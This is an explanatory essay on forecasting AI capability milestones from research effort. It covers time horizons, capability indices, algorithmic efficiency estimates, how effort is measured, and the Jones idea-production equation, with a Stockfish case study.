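# Research effort and the rate of progress on AI capability milestones

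## What it means to forecast a milestone from research effort

Forecasts about artificial intelligence usually give a date, such as the year when a system will drive a taxi in any city or do a month of a programmer's work unaided. One way to estimate that date is to measure how many people and how much money and computing are going into a problem, and how fast the results are improving, then work out how long the remaining progress should take. In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) proposed a research programme to find the historical rate of progress in each area of AI and link it to research effort, hardware and data. Much of the data he wanted did not exist at the time, and some of it still doesn't.

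Such a forecast concerns a *capability milestone*, a specified thing an AI system can do, with a test for whether a system has done it. Beating the European Go champion in formal games, as DeepMind's AlphaGo program did, is a milestone, but "understanding Go" is not, because there is no agreed test for it. *Research effort* is the labour, money and computing used for research on a problem over a given period. The forecast also needs a *progress scale* to measure advances towards the milestone, such as a chess rating, a test score or a *time horizon*. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

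### Effort, productivity and difficulty

The arrival date depends on how much effort people apply each year, how productive that effort is, and how much the milestone needs. The total effort that a milestone turns out to need, given the methods and computing available, is its *difficulty*. In the simplest case:

years to arrival = difficulty ÷ (effort per year × productivity)

A hypothetical milestone might need 1,000 researcher-years, where a researcher-year is one person's work for a year at some standard rate. A team of 50 working at that rate would reach it in 20 years, and a team of 100 in 10. Once the project is over, the team size and duration are known, so the difficulty can be calculated from the rate of work, or the rate from the difficulty. If 50 people worked at the standard rate for 20 years, the milestone needed 1,000 researcher-years. If it needed 2,000 and the same team took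 20 years, they must have worked at twice the standard rate.

The drop from 20 years to 10 is optimistic. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* why extra researchers add less than their numbers suggest: they may duplicate one another's work, and some problems can't be solved until others have been. If 50 newcomers add only 60 per cent as much as the original 50, the team of 100 needs 12.5 years.

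While a project is still running, nobody knows how difficult it is, and often only its pace can be observed. Suppose the team of 50 is a fifth of the way after four years. The milestone may need 1,000 researcher-years, with the team working at the standard rate. Or it may need 2,000, with the team working at double the rate because it has a very large computer. The pace is the same in both cases, and so is the simple forecast of 16 more years. If the team then loses the computer, the wait is still 16 years in the first case. In the second, the team returns to the standard rate with 1,600 researcher-years left, so the wait goes from 16 years to 32. A forecaster who knows only the pace can't tell which case applies, and so can't foresee this delay.

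Something similar happened with computer chips. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on Moore's law, the doubling of chip density every two years. Maintaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the time they wrote as it had in the early 1970s. Growing research effort made up for the fall in each researcher's productivity.

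### Effort that grows

*Current effort* is what people spend in a given year, and *cumulative effort* is everything they have spent so far. If the team of 50 doubles every year, to 100, 200, 400 and 800, its cumulative effort grows from 50 researcher-years to 150, 350, 750 and 1,550. The team reaches the 1,000 researcher-year milestone early in its fifth year, while a constant team of 50 would need 20 years. With this doubling, the latest year always accounts for more than half of the cumulative effort.

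Also, while research effort is growing fast, a large error about a milestone's difficulty can lead to only a small error in its forecast date. If the milestone really needs 2,000 researcher-years, the constant team reaches it 20 years later than forecast and the doubling team about one year later.

A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year grows *exponentially*, and its *doubling time* is the time it takes to double. Tripling every year means doubling about every 7.6 months. Economists often give the growth rate as the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, which is 0.69 for doubling every year and 1.10 for tripling.

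*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes AI progress in terms of elasticities. An *elasticity* is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. If an output is proportional to an input raised to the power 0.5, the elasticity is 0.5, and doubling the input multiplies the output by about 1.41.

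The *returns to research*, or *r*, are the long-run growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, uses a version in which an *r* of 1 means that doubling cumulative effort doubles efficiency, and an *r* of 2 means that it quadruples efficiency. A forecaster can quickly estimate *r* by dividing the observed growth rate of the output by that of the input, which gives the *growth-rate ratio*. Most problems with this estimate arise because it doesn't hold the other inputs fixed.

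### What the computing is for

Efficiency here is usually *algorithmic efficiency*, meaning how little computing a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Halving the computing needed doubles the efficiency. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient reference point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match its accuracy at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

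Developers use *training compute* for the final runs that produce the models they release or test, and *experimental compute* to try out ideas outside those runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes the work that comes before a final run: experiments at various sizes, generating synthetic data, and training models that are never released. This work accounts for most R&D compute spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

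The compute used to train a model and a lab's overall research effort can move in opposite directions. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, while its yearly spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A forecaster who measured research effort by training compute would have recorded a decrease.

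### Inputs that rise together

Nearly every measure of AI effort and progress has risen at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year over 2023–2025, that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. For algorithmic efficiency they settle on threefold a year, though other estimates in their collection range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* puts private investment in AI start-ups at $7 billion in 2012 and $40 billion in 2018. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) finds that performance measures combining many benchmarks also grow exponentially, though far more slowly than doubling every two years.

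Any two quantities that grow exponentially will fit a power law perfectly, even if they are unrelated. If staff double every year and efficiency quadruples, efficiency grows as the square of staff, but also as the square of anything else that doubles every year.

Growth rates from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, show how much this leaves open. In natural logarithms, OpenAI's spending on computing grew by about 1.3 a year after late 2022 and its staff by about 0.85, while the training efficiency of language models grew by about 1.1. Suppose, as a simplification, that efficiency growth is a weighted sum of the growth of the two inputs:

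1.1 = (weight on staff × 0.85) + (weight on computing × 1.3)

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this. Three of them:

| Who gets the credit | Weight on staff | Weight on computing | Yearly efficiency gain, both inputs growing | Yearly efficiency gain, staff growing and computing frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 1.29 | 0 | 3.0× | 3.0× |
| Half each | 0.65 | 0.42 | 3.0× | 1.7× |
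| Computing only | 0 | 0.85 | 3.0× | none |

All three rows match the past exactly, but their forecasts differ as soon as one input stops growing, which is when a forecast is most useful. Modellers sometimes fill this kind of gap with an assumption. For instance, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* attributes half of recent AI progress to more computing and half to better software, a split that is a sensible placeholder but has not been measured.

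There is a further complication, which is that efficiency gains can themselves depend on computing. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the LSTM, an older kind of network for handling language, with the transformer, the design that largely replaced it. On a budget of 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient. At 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations it was 26 times as efficient. Nobody had to invent anything between those two budgets; thirty times more computing made the same invention worth about four times as much. Both figures come from small models, and Epoch AI is wary of the same experiments' extrapolation to frontier scale, five orders of magnitude further up. Still, the direction of the error is fairly clear. Chan and colleagues conclude that confounding of this kind pushes estimates of *r* upward, so that *r* would be lower in a world where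 computing grew slowly or not at all. (They also list things that could push the true figure the other way, such as improvements made after the main training phase, which most estimates leave out.)

Progress also increases research effort, because better models bring in customers and investors whose money pays for more chips and researchers. Cunningham and colleagues model this as an economic feedback loop. Some of the correlation between spending and progress therefore comes from the effect of progress on spending.

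Surveying AI researchers has not settled how much progress depends on research effort. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked respondents to imagine the previous decade with only half as much of each of five inputs in turn. They expected that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least. But they rated all five inputs as substantial, and the paper suggests that some respondents misunderstood the question, because so many answered 0 or 100 per cent.

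Cases where the inputs moved separately would give better evidence. Ho and Whitfill suggest creating some by giving researchers computing budgets of random size and seeing how much each discovers. They acknowledge that this would be expensive, and that testing ideas at the largest scale takes the computing power of a frontier company.

### When the method changes

All of this assumes that the field carries on in roughly the same way. A *method shift* occurs when a field replaces its main approach with one whose progress does not continue the old trend. The move from LSTMs to transformers fits this definition, because transformer performance improves more steeply with added computing, so extrapolating from the LSTM results would have given the wrong forecast. In the invented example, suppose that after four years someone finds an approach that needs 300 researcher-years from scratch. The 800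 researcher-years left on the old route no longer matter, the 200 already spent may not help, and the team of 50 finishes in 6 more years instead of 16.

### The order of work

Forecasting a milestone from research effort takes six steps, and readers can judge a forecast by checking how the forecaster handled each one.

1. Choose the measures. A count of researchers, a budget and a stock of chips can grow at very different rates, and so can two scales of progress.
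2. Estimate how strongly progress responds to effort, using an equation that links them, and work out as far as possible which input did the work.
3. Estimate what is left. This is easier when the progress scale has a known end point and partial results show up on it along the way. Some milestones offer neither.
4. Check whether the field has changed its method, or is about to. If it has, the answers to steps 2 and 3 may describe an approach that no longer matters.
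5. Test the procedure on past cases, including projects that took much longer than their planners expected.
6. Allow for changes in effort. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, and a company cannot triple its budget every year indefinitely. Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, wanted regular forecasts that give a range of outcomes for different levels of effort, data and hardware. Without them, he argued, breakthroughs may look more surprising than they should.

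## Choosing measures of progress and of effort

The most familiar measure of progress in AI is the percentage of test questions that a system answers correctly. It makes a poor scale for forecasting, because it moves a lot in the middle of its range and hardly at all near 0 and 100. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that the first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much the better model. They describe the pattern with an S-shaped curve:

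score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The slope is lower when the questions vary more in difficulty.

Suppose the slope is 1 and a model's capability starts equal to the test's difficulty. As its capability rises one unit at a time, its score goes from 50 per cent to 73, 88, 95 and 98, so the gains shrink from 23 points to 15, 7 and 3. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the first gain would predict 119 per cent after three steps. At the bottom of the curve, a straight line predicts too little. A model that goes from 2 per cent to 5 and then 12 seems to be improving slowly, but its next two steps take it to 27 and 50.

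Taking the log-odds of the score, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), undoes the curve, so 88 per cent becomes about 2 and 95 per cent about 3. This works badly at the extremes. On a test of 100 questions, one more right answer adds 0.04 units at 50 per cent and 0.70 units at 98 per cent, so a single lucky guess can look like a real advance. Real tests also have limits other than 0 and 100 per cent. Random guessing scores 25 per cent on questions with four options, and mistakes in the answer key put the ceiling below 100.

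### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses human working time as its scale instead. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, and the longest take 30 hours. METR paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted this curve to its successes and failures:

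probability of success = σ(β × (ln horizon − ln task time))

This is the same S-shaped curve, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. Fitting the curve gives the horizon and the steepness β that best match each model's record. When the task time equals the horizon, the term in brackets is zero and the model succeeds half the time.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80 per cent success is four to six times shorter than the one for 50 per cent. A β of 0.86 makes it five times shorter. On that curve, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of one hour succeeds on 80 per cent of 12-minute tasks, 36 per cent of two-hour tasks and 12 per cent of ten-hour tasks.

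The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. It doubled every 207 days (95 per cent confidence interval 166 to 240 days). At 80 per cent success the doubling time was 204 days, so the choice of success rate barely affects the trend, though it changes the level considerably. The researchers trust the trend more than any single model's value, because a batch of tasks that happens to be easy raises every model's horizon together.

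GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. It also doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours.

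The level also depends on whose time METR measures. Most of the people it timed were new to the task, as a freelancer or a new employee would be. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, contractors new to the work took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A horizon of ten hours based on the contractors' times might be one hour based on the maintainers'.

### Choosing the window

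A forecaster who extends the trend has to choose its start date. In January 2026 METR recalculated the horizons with a larger set of tasks, which it calls Time Horizon 1.1. The doubling time was 196.5 days measured from 2019 and 88.6 days measured from 2024.

One possible milestone is a horizon of one work month, or 167 hours. A model at 16 hours must improve by a factor of 167 ÷ 16, or 10.4, which is 3.4 doublings. That takes about 665 days at the full-series rate and 300 days at the rate since 2024. If a model stood at exactly 16 hours in May 2026, it would reach the milestone in March 2028 at the first rate and March 2027 at the second. Neither rate is exact, because METR corrected a mistake in its fitting in March 2026. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the milestone would arrive between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

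The long window includes more models, so one unusual release affects it less. But it averages over years in which developers worked in different ways, and o3 already lay above the long-run line by more than chance would easily explain. The short window is more relevant if something really changed in 2024, but misleading if a few good releases happened to fall close together. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) sensibly projects both, fitting one line from 2019 and another from 2023. It refits each line 10,000 times on random selections of the models to get a range of dates. The paper notes that this range accounts for uncertainty from the choice of models, but not for any doubt about METR's tasks.

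Doubt about the tasks is now the larger problem. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and the best models have started to solve some of the hardest ones. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, more than the distance from 16 hours to a work month. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

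In May 2026, METR added one more model to its chart, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and posted the warning the same day. *The Customer Is the Builder* leaves out every model above the limit. This is the right rule for fitting a trend, but it means the line is fitted to older models at a time when forecasters most want to know about the newest.

Even below the limit, equal multiples of human time may not be equal increases in difficulty for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead let the data determine the shape of the curve, and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore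 much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also note that experts supplied 29 per cent of the task times, because METR had no valid timings for those tasks.

GPT-4's horizon, from March 2023, was about 4 minutes, and o1's, from December 2024, was about 40 minutes. Most of that tenfold rise lies in the flat part of the curve, so it probably took less improvement than the chart suggests. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the growth is exponential, and the next doublings all lie on the steeper part.

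### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses models' scores on each test, rather than human time, to infer how hard the test is. Epoch AI publishes the index in a rescaled version of the units used by Ho and colleagues, who developed the method. They started with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible model-test pairs. They then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores through the S-shaped curve at the beginning of this section.

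In an example with two tests, both with a slope of 1, model X scores 90 per cent on test A and 20 per cent on test B. The log-odds of these scores place X 2.2 units above the difficulty of A and 1.4 below that of B, so B is 3.6 units harder than A. Model Y takes only test B and scores 50 per cent, which places it at B's difficulty, 1.4 units above X. The method would then predict a score of 97 per cent for Y on test A. With enough overlaps of this kind, old and new models can be placed on one scale, even if no single test could distinguish between them all.

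The scale's zero point is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so GPT-5 can't be called 66 per cent more capable than GPT-4, because a different zero point would give a different percentage. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

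A forecaster who needs percentage growth, for example to calculate an elasticity, has to convert the index into a quantity that grows by multiplication. Cunningham and colleagues do this by taking the exponential of the index. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, propose that such choices favor the version of the measure that should grow exponentially when research effort does.

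Ho and colleagues think their method makes the newest tests look harder than they are. Nearly every model scores close to zero on a new test, where the curve is flat, so the scores give little information about how far the models are from doing well. Anyone who uses a new test's estimated difficulty as a target will therefore tend to forecast too late a date for reaching it.

A single number also hides specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a programming test than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test involving images. For a milestone in one field, it's worth checking whether scores in that field follow the index.

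Ho and colleagues found that progress sped up around April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. This supports the shorter window for the time horizon, but less firmly than the near-doubling suggests, because their procedure also found an acceleration 38 per cent of the time when they ran it on artificial data that had none.

The newest reading comes from Anthropic's own version of the index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and reported in November 2026 that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI models that help with the research.

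This figure calls for caution. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's overall estimate is that the pace is about twice the earlier one, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The figures include unreleased models, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. A company that is catching up can double its pace without changing how fast the best result in the field advances.

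### From test tasks to real ones

Since the time horizon becomes unreliable above 16 hours, some forecasters use a capability index to estimate longer horizons. Ho and colleagues predicted the logarithm of a model's horizon from its capability with an R² of 0.85, and Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's published index correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index in this way to estimate that the strongest models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate assumes that the relationship between capability and horizon, which METR could check only on shorter tasks, also holds on longer ones.

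Naam objects that real work looks nothing like this. OpenAI and Google have published success rates for AI on their researchers' own tasks. He calculates from these that, at 80 per cent success, the models handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The horizons that forecasters derive from the index at the same success rate are 33 and 41 times as long.

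Part of this gap comes from whose time is measured. An expert may need only a tenth of the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and METR's contractors were up to 18 times slower than its maintainers. Dividing the gap by ten still leaves a factor of three or four. Messier work probably explains some of that, since Kwa and colleagues found that models do worse on messy tasks than on tidier ones of the same length.

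If the gap stays at a factor of 33, forecasts of real work based on METR's trend only need to be pushed back. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so AI would reach a month of real work about 450 days after it reaches a month-long test task at the faster rate, and about 990 days after at the slower rate. Naam believes the gap is widening, and if he is right, the trend is too steep for real work. A forecaster should decide early whether the milestone is a test result or a useful job, and apply the trend only to test results.

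### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency avoids the problem of arbitrary units, because a doubling means the same thing whatever the test. But researchers can't measure efficiency directly. They infer it from the improvement that extra computing doesn't explain, so a different assumption about the effect of computing changes the estimates for the whole series.

Ho and colleagues' calculation shows how. They write a model's capability as

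capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from more computing and b is the quality of the methods. To find k they compare models of different sizes that a developer built from the same recipe, using three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. The average is 0.168. Among the best models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297 ÷ 0.168</sup>, or about 6, each year. Using the LLaMA 2 models alone they get a factor of 4, and with LLaMA 3.1 a factor of 20. Their full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress at all, to 50.

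Other estimates differ in what they cover. Cunningham and colleagues list these three:

- **Threefold a year**, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.
- **3.5-fold a year**, from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), covers the whole process of making a model, including the training that comes after pretraining.
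- **Tenfold a year**, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), also covers the whole process.

Over three years these come to 27-fold, 43-fold and 1,000-fold. The wider coverage explains very little of the spread, because the second and third estimates both claim to cover everything and still differ by a factor of more than 20 after three years. Some of the rest may come from missing data. Cunningham and colleagues note that companies have published little about the training compute of their models since 2024, and without that figure an efficiency estimate is partly guesswork. (There are lower estimates for pretraining too, of 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest.)

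A forecaster can choose a measure of progress that covers the same work as the measure of effort. A company's staff work on every stage of training, so comparing growth in their number with gains in pretraining efficiency alone leaves out part of what they achieved and makes research look less productive than it is.

### Counting effort

The obvious measures of effort each have their own faults.

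| Measure | Can rise without more research when | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | a company hires sales and support staff | computing, and differences in skill |
| Authors | papers carry more names | people who don't publish |
| Papers | researchers split their results into smaller pieces | work that companies keep secret |
| Spending | wages or chip prices go up | the extra work that cheaper chips make possible |
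| Computing | a company buys chips to serve its customers | people |

Papers are also an imperfect measure of effort because they are as much an output of research as an input. Erdil and colleagues make a similar point about patents, which economists use to measure both inputs and outputs, and whose number can change because of changes in the law.

The boundary of the field often matters more than the choice of unit. Someone who wants to know how much effort went into chess programs could count the people working on the leading programs, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. Erdil and colleagues observe that in a young field the narrow count can grow much faster, because it starts from so little. Suppose that in five years the leading teams grow from 5 people to 50 and the wider field from 1,000 to 2,000, while efficiency rises tenfold. The growth-rate ratio is 1 with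 the narrow count and 3.3 with the broad one. Neither count is wrong, but a forecast that takes the ratio from one and the future growth of effort from the other will be. (Chess offers an unusually direct alternative, in the number of tests that developers run on the Stockfish program.)

A narrow count of research effort also misses discoveries made in other fields. Bloom and his colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light in their study of research productivity, but left it out because the advances had come from work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they could find no way to add up the relevant research. A field that borrows many ideas will look more productive than its own researchers are, and its progress may slow for no visible reason when there are fewer ideas left to borrow.

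Growth in spending overstates growth in research effort when wages rise. If a field's spending triples while its wages rise by half, it employs only twice as many people. Bloom and his colleagues corrected for this by dividing spending by wages. Erdil and colleagues, citing research by Ekerdt and Wu, doubt that this correction is always enough. When a field expands quickly, its newest hires may be less productive than the average existing researcher, in which case even an accurate headcount overstates the growth in effort.

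Researchers rarely measure effort by asking people how long their work took, but METR did so for the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024, the volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold gain in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each step. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that both approaches gave about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, per one per cent gain in speed. A 33-fold gain is about 350 successive gains of one per cent, so the total would be about 5,600 hours, a little under three years of full-time work for one person. METR calls the cost figure very uncertain. The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so counting only the 82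 successful steps would leave out most of the effort.

### What the AI companies' figures cover

The figures for AI companies are much rougher. Epoch AI estimates that their staff grew two- to threefold a year, and Whitfill and Wu found the same range for Anthropic and OpenAI over 2022–2024. Both counts include people who do no research. If a company hires salespeople faster than scientists, the growth in its headcount overstates the growth in its research labour.

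The main difficulty in measuring computing is knowing how much of it goes into research. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development compute outside final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar proportions for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly documented models. Outsiders most often estimate training compute, which therefore covers perhaps a tenth of research and development compute.

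Forecasters often use the growth of the world's stock of AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year, as a proxy for the growth of research computing, which few companies disclose. The stock also includes chips used to serve customers, and if their share is growing, research computing is growing more slowly than the total. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures for what companies spend on running AI models as research assistants. This spending was probably small until recently, but in July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

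### Adding the inputs together

To get a single growth rate for effort, Cunningham and colleagues weight each input by its share of spending:

growth of effort = sum of (each input's share of spending × its growth rate)

The weights are shares of spending because a company that spends its money well gets equal value from the last dollar it spends on each input. Suppose it spends $1 million on researchers and $2 million on computing. One per cent more labour costs $10,000 and one per cent more computing costs $20,000. If each dollar buys the same amount of extra research, the extra computing must add twice as much as the extra labour. The formula defines effort so that one per cent more of every input is one per cent more effort. The extra labour must therefore add a third of a per cent to effort and the extra computing two thirds, the same as their shares of spending.

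Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing models goes on researchers' salaries. Taking labour as a third and computing as the other two thirds, with yearly growth of 2.5-fold for staff and 3.3-fold for chips, the natural logarithms give

(1/3 × 0.92) + (2/3 × 1.19) = 1.10

which is growth of about threefold a year. The result is quite sturdy. If staff grow only twofold it falls to 2.8-fold, and if they grow threefold it rises to 3.2-fold. Swapping the two shares gives 2.7-fold. All these answers are close because labour and computing have been growing at similar rates.

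The formula's weak point is its assumption that companies divide their money well. A company that can't buy as many chips as it wants would gain more from an extra dollar of computing than from an extra dollar of wages, so the formula would give computing too little weight. Cunningham and colleagues accept that companies may not get the balance right, in which case the shares would show only what each company believes is most productive.

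A forecaster can also estimate the growth of effort from total spending by correcting for changes in prices. This is difficult because wages and computing costs move in opposite directions and, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, no ready-made price index covers the mixture. Suppose that in the example above wages rise by 20 per cent a year and the price of computing falls by 30 per cent. Spending would then grow 2.5-fold a year while effort grows threefold. A forecaster who corrected for wages alone, as Bloom and his colleagues did, would estimate that effort grows only 2.1-fold.

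With effort growing threefold a year, the growth-rate ratio is 1.0 if efficiency also grows threefold, 1.1 if it grows 3.5-fold and 2.1 if it grows tenfold. The choice of efficiency estimate therefore matters far more here than the exact mix of staff and chips.

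## Estimating how strongly progress responds to effort

The growth-rate ratio takes only two growth rates and a division, but it merges two effects that a forecaster may need to keep apart. More research speeds a field up. The field's own progress slows it down, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. The economist Charles Jones put both effects into one equation in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy. Economists have since used it for computer hardware, farming and medicine, and Erdil and colleagues use it for software:

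growth rate of A = θ × A<sup>−β</sup> × I<sup>λ</sup>

Here A is the efficiency the field has reached and I is its research effort per year. The constant θ (theta) just makes the units match.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the growth rate rises when more effort is applied at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is below 1, doubling effort less than doubles the growth rate, because people duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0, effort makes no difference. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 0.71, unless effort rises to make up for it.

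Suppose both exponents are 0.5 and efficiency is growing by 30 per cent a year. If effort stays flat, growth will have fallen to 21 per cent by the time efficiency has doubled. If effort doubles along with efficiency, growth stays at 30 per cent.

### Where the growth-rate ratio comes from

For growth to hold steady like that, the gain from rising effort has to cancel the loss from rising efficiency exactly:

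λ × growth of effort = β × growth of efficiency

Dividing both sides by β and by the growth of effort gives

λ ÷ β = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of effort

The left-hand side is *r*, so the growth-rate ratio equals *r* when both series grow at steady rates.

When they don't, a formula from Cunningham and colleagues gives the direction of the error. In the notation used here, it is

proportional change in the growth rate per year = λ × growth of effort − β × growth of efficiency

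The ratio overestimates the true *r* if a field's growth is slowing, because the left-hand side is then negative, and underestimates it if growth is speeding up. In the extreme case, effort is constant but efficiency still rises, so the ratio divides a positive number by zero and gives an infinite *r*, whatever the true value is.

The error shrinks as the field settles towards its long-run growth rate, but this can happen slowly. Near the long-run rate, the remaining gap closes each year by a fraction of about λ times the growth rate of effort. If λ is 0.4 and effort grows by 20 per cent a year, the gap closes by 8 per cent a year, and half of it remains after almost nine years. Erdil and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They find that the ratio works well if effort keeps rising and λ is large, but can be very misleading if λ is small.

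### Separating λ from β

With enough data, a forecaster can estimate both exponents directly. Taking logarithms turns the Jones equation into a straight-line relationship that ordinary regression can fit:

log(growth rate) = log θ − β × log A + λ × log I

With three unknowns, the forecaster needs at least three growth rates, and therefore at least four measurements of efficiency. Real data are noisy, so in practice the forecaster needs many more. Efficiency also has to rise in every period, because a negative growth rate has no logarithm.

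Most of all, effort and efficiency have to change separately. If growth in a field falls from 30 to 21 per cent while efficiency doubles and effort stays flat, β is about 0.5. If effort then doubles within a few months, before efficiency has changed much, and growth rises to 28 per cent, λ is about 0.4 and *r* is about 0.8.

In another field, effort and efficiency double together every few years and growth stays at 30 per cent. Exponents of 0.4 and 0.4 fit this perfectly, as do 1.4 and 1.4, or 0 and 0. If both exponents are 0, ideas never get harder to find and research effort has no effect. If the forecaster assumes that effort matters, the data give an *r* of exactly 1, but they can't support that assumption.

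### Stockfish

Stockfish, an open-source chess program, is closer to the first of these imaginary fields than most real fields are. Its developers have updated it frequently since 2013 and test proposed changes on Fishtest, a network of computers that plays a modified version against the current one. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests Fishtest completed each day.

For efficiency they started with Stockfish's Elo rating, the standard measure of strength in chess. The project publishes figures on how much the rating rises when the program gets more computing time, and these allow a conversion:

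efficiency factor = e<sup>rating gain ÷ 142.987</sup>

A gain of 99 points counts as a doubling of efficiency, because running the old version twice as fast would have produced the same gain. A gain of 300 points counts as a factor of about eight. The conversion assumes that doubling the speed adds the same number of points however strong the program is.

This gave 255 usable measurements of efficiency and a daily record of effort. The fitted values were:

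| | Best estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| *r* = λ ÷ β | 0.825 | 0.15 |

With these values, doubling the number of tests makes efficiency grow 31 per cent faster, and each doubling of efficiency slows its growth by 28 per cent.

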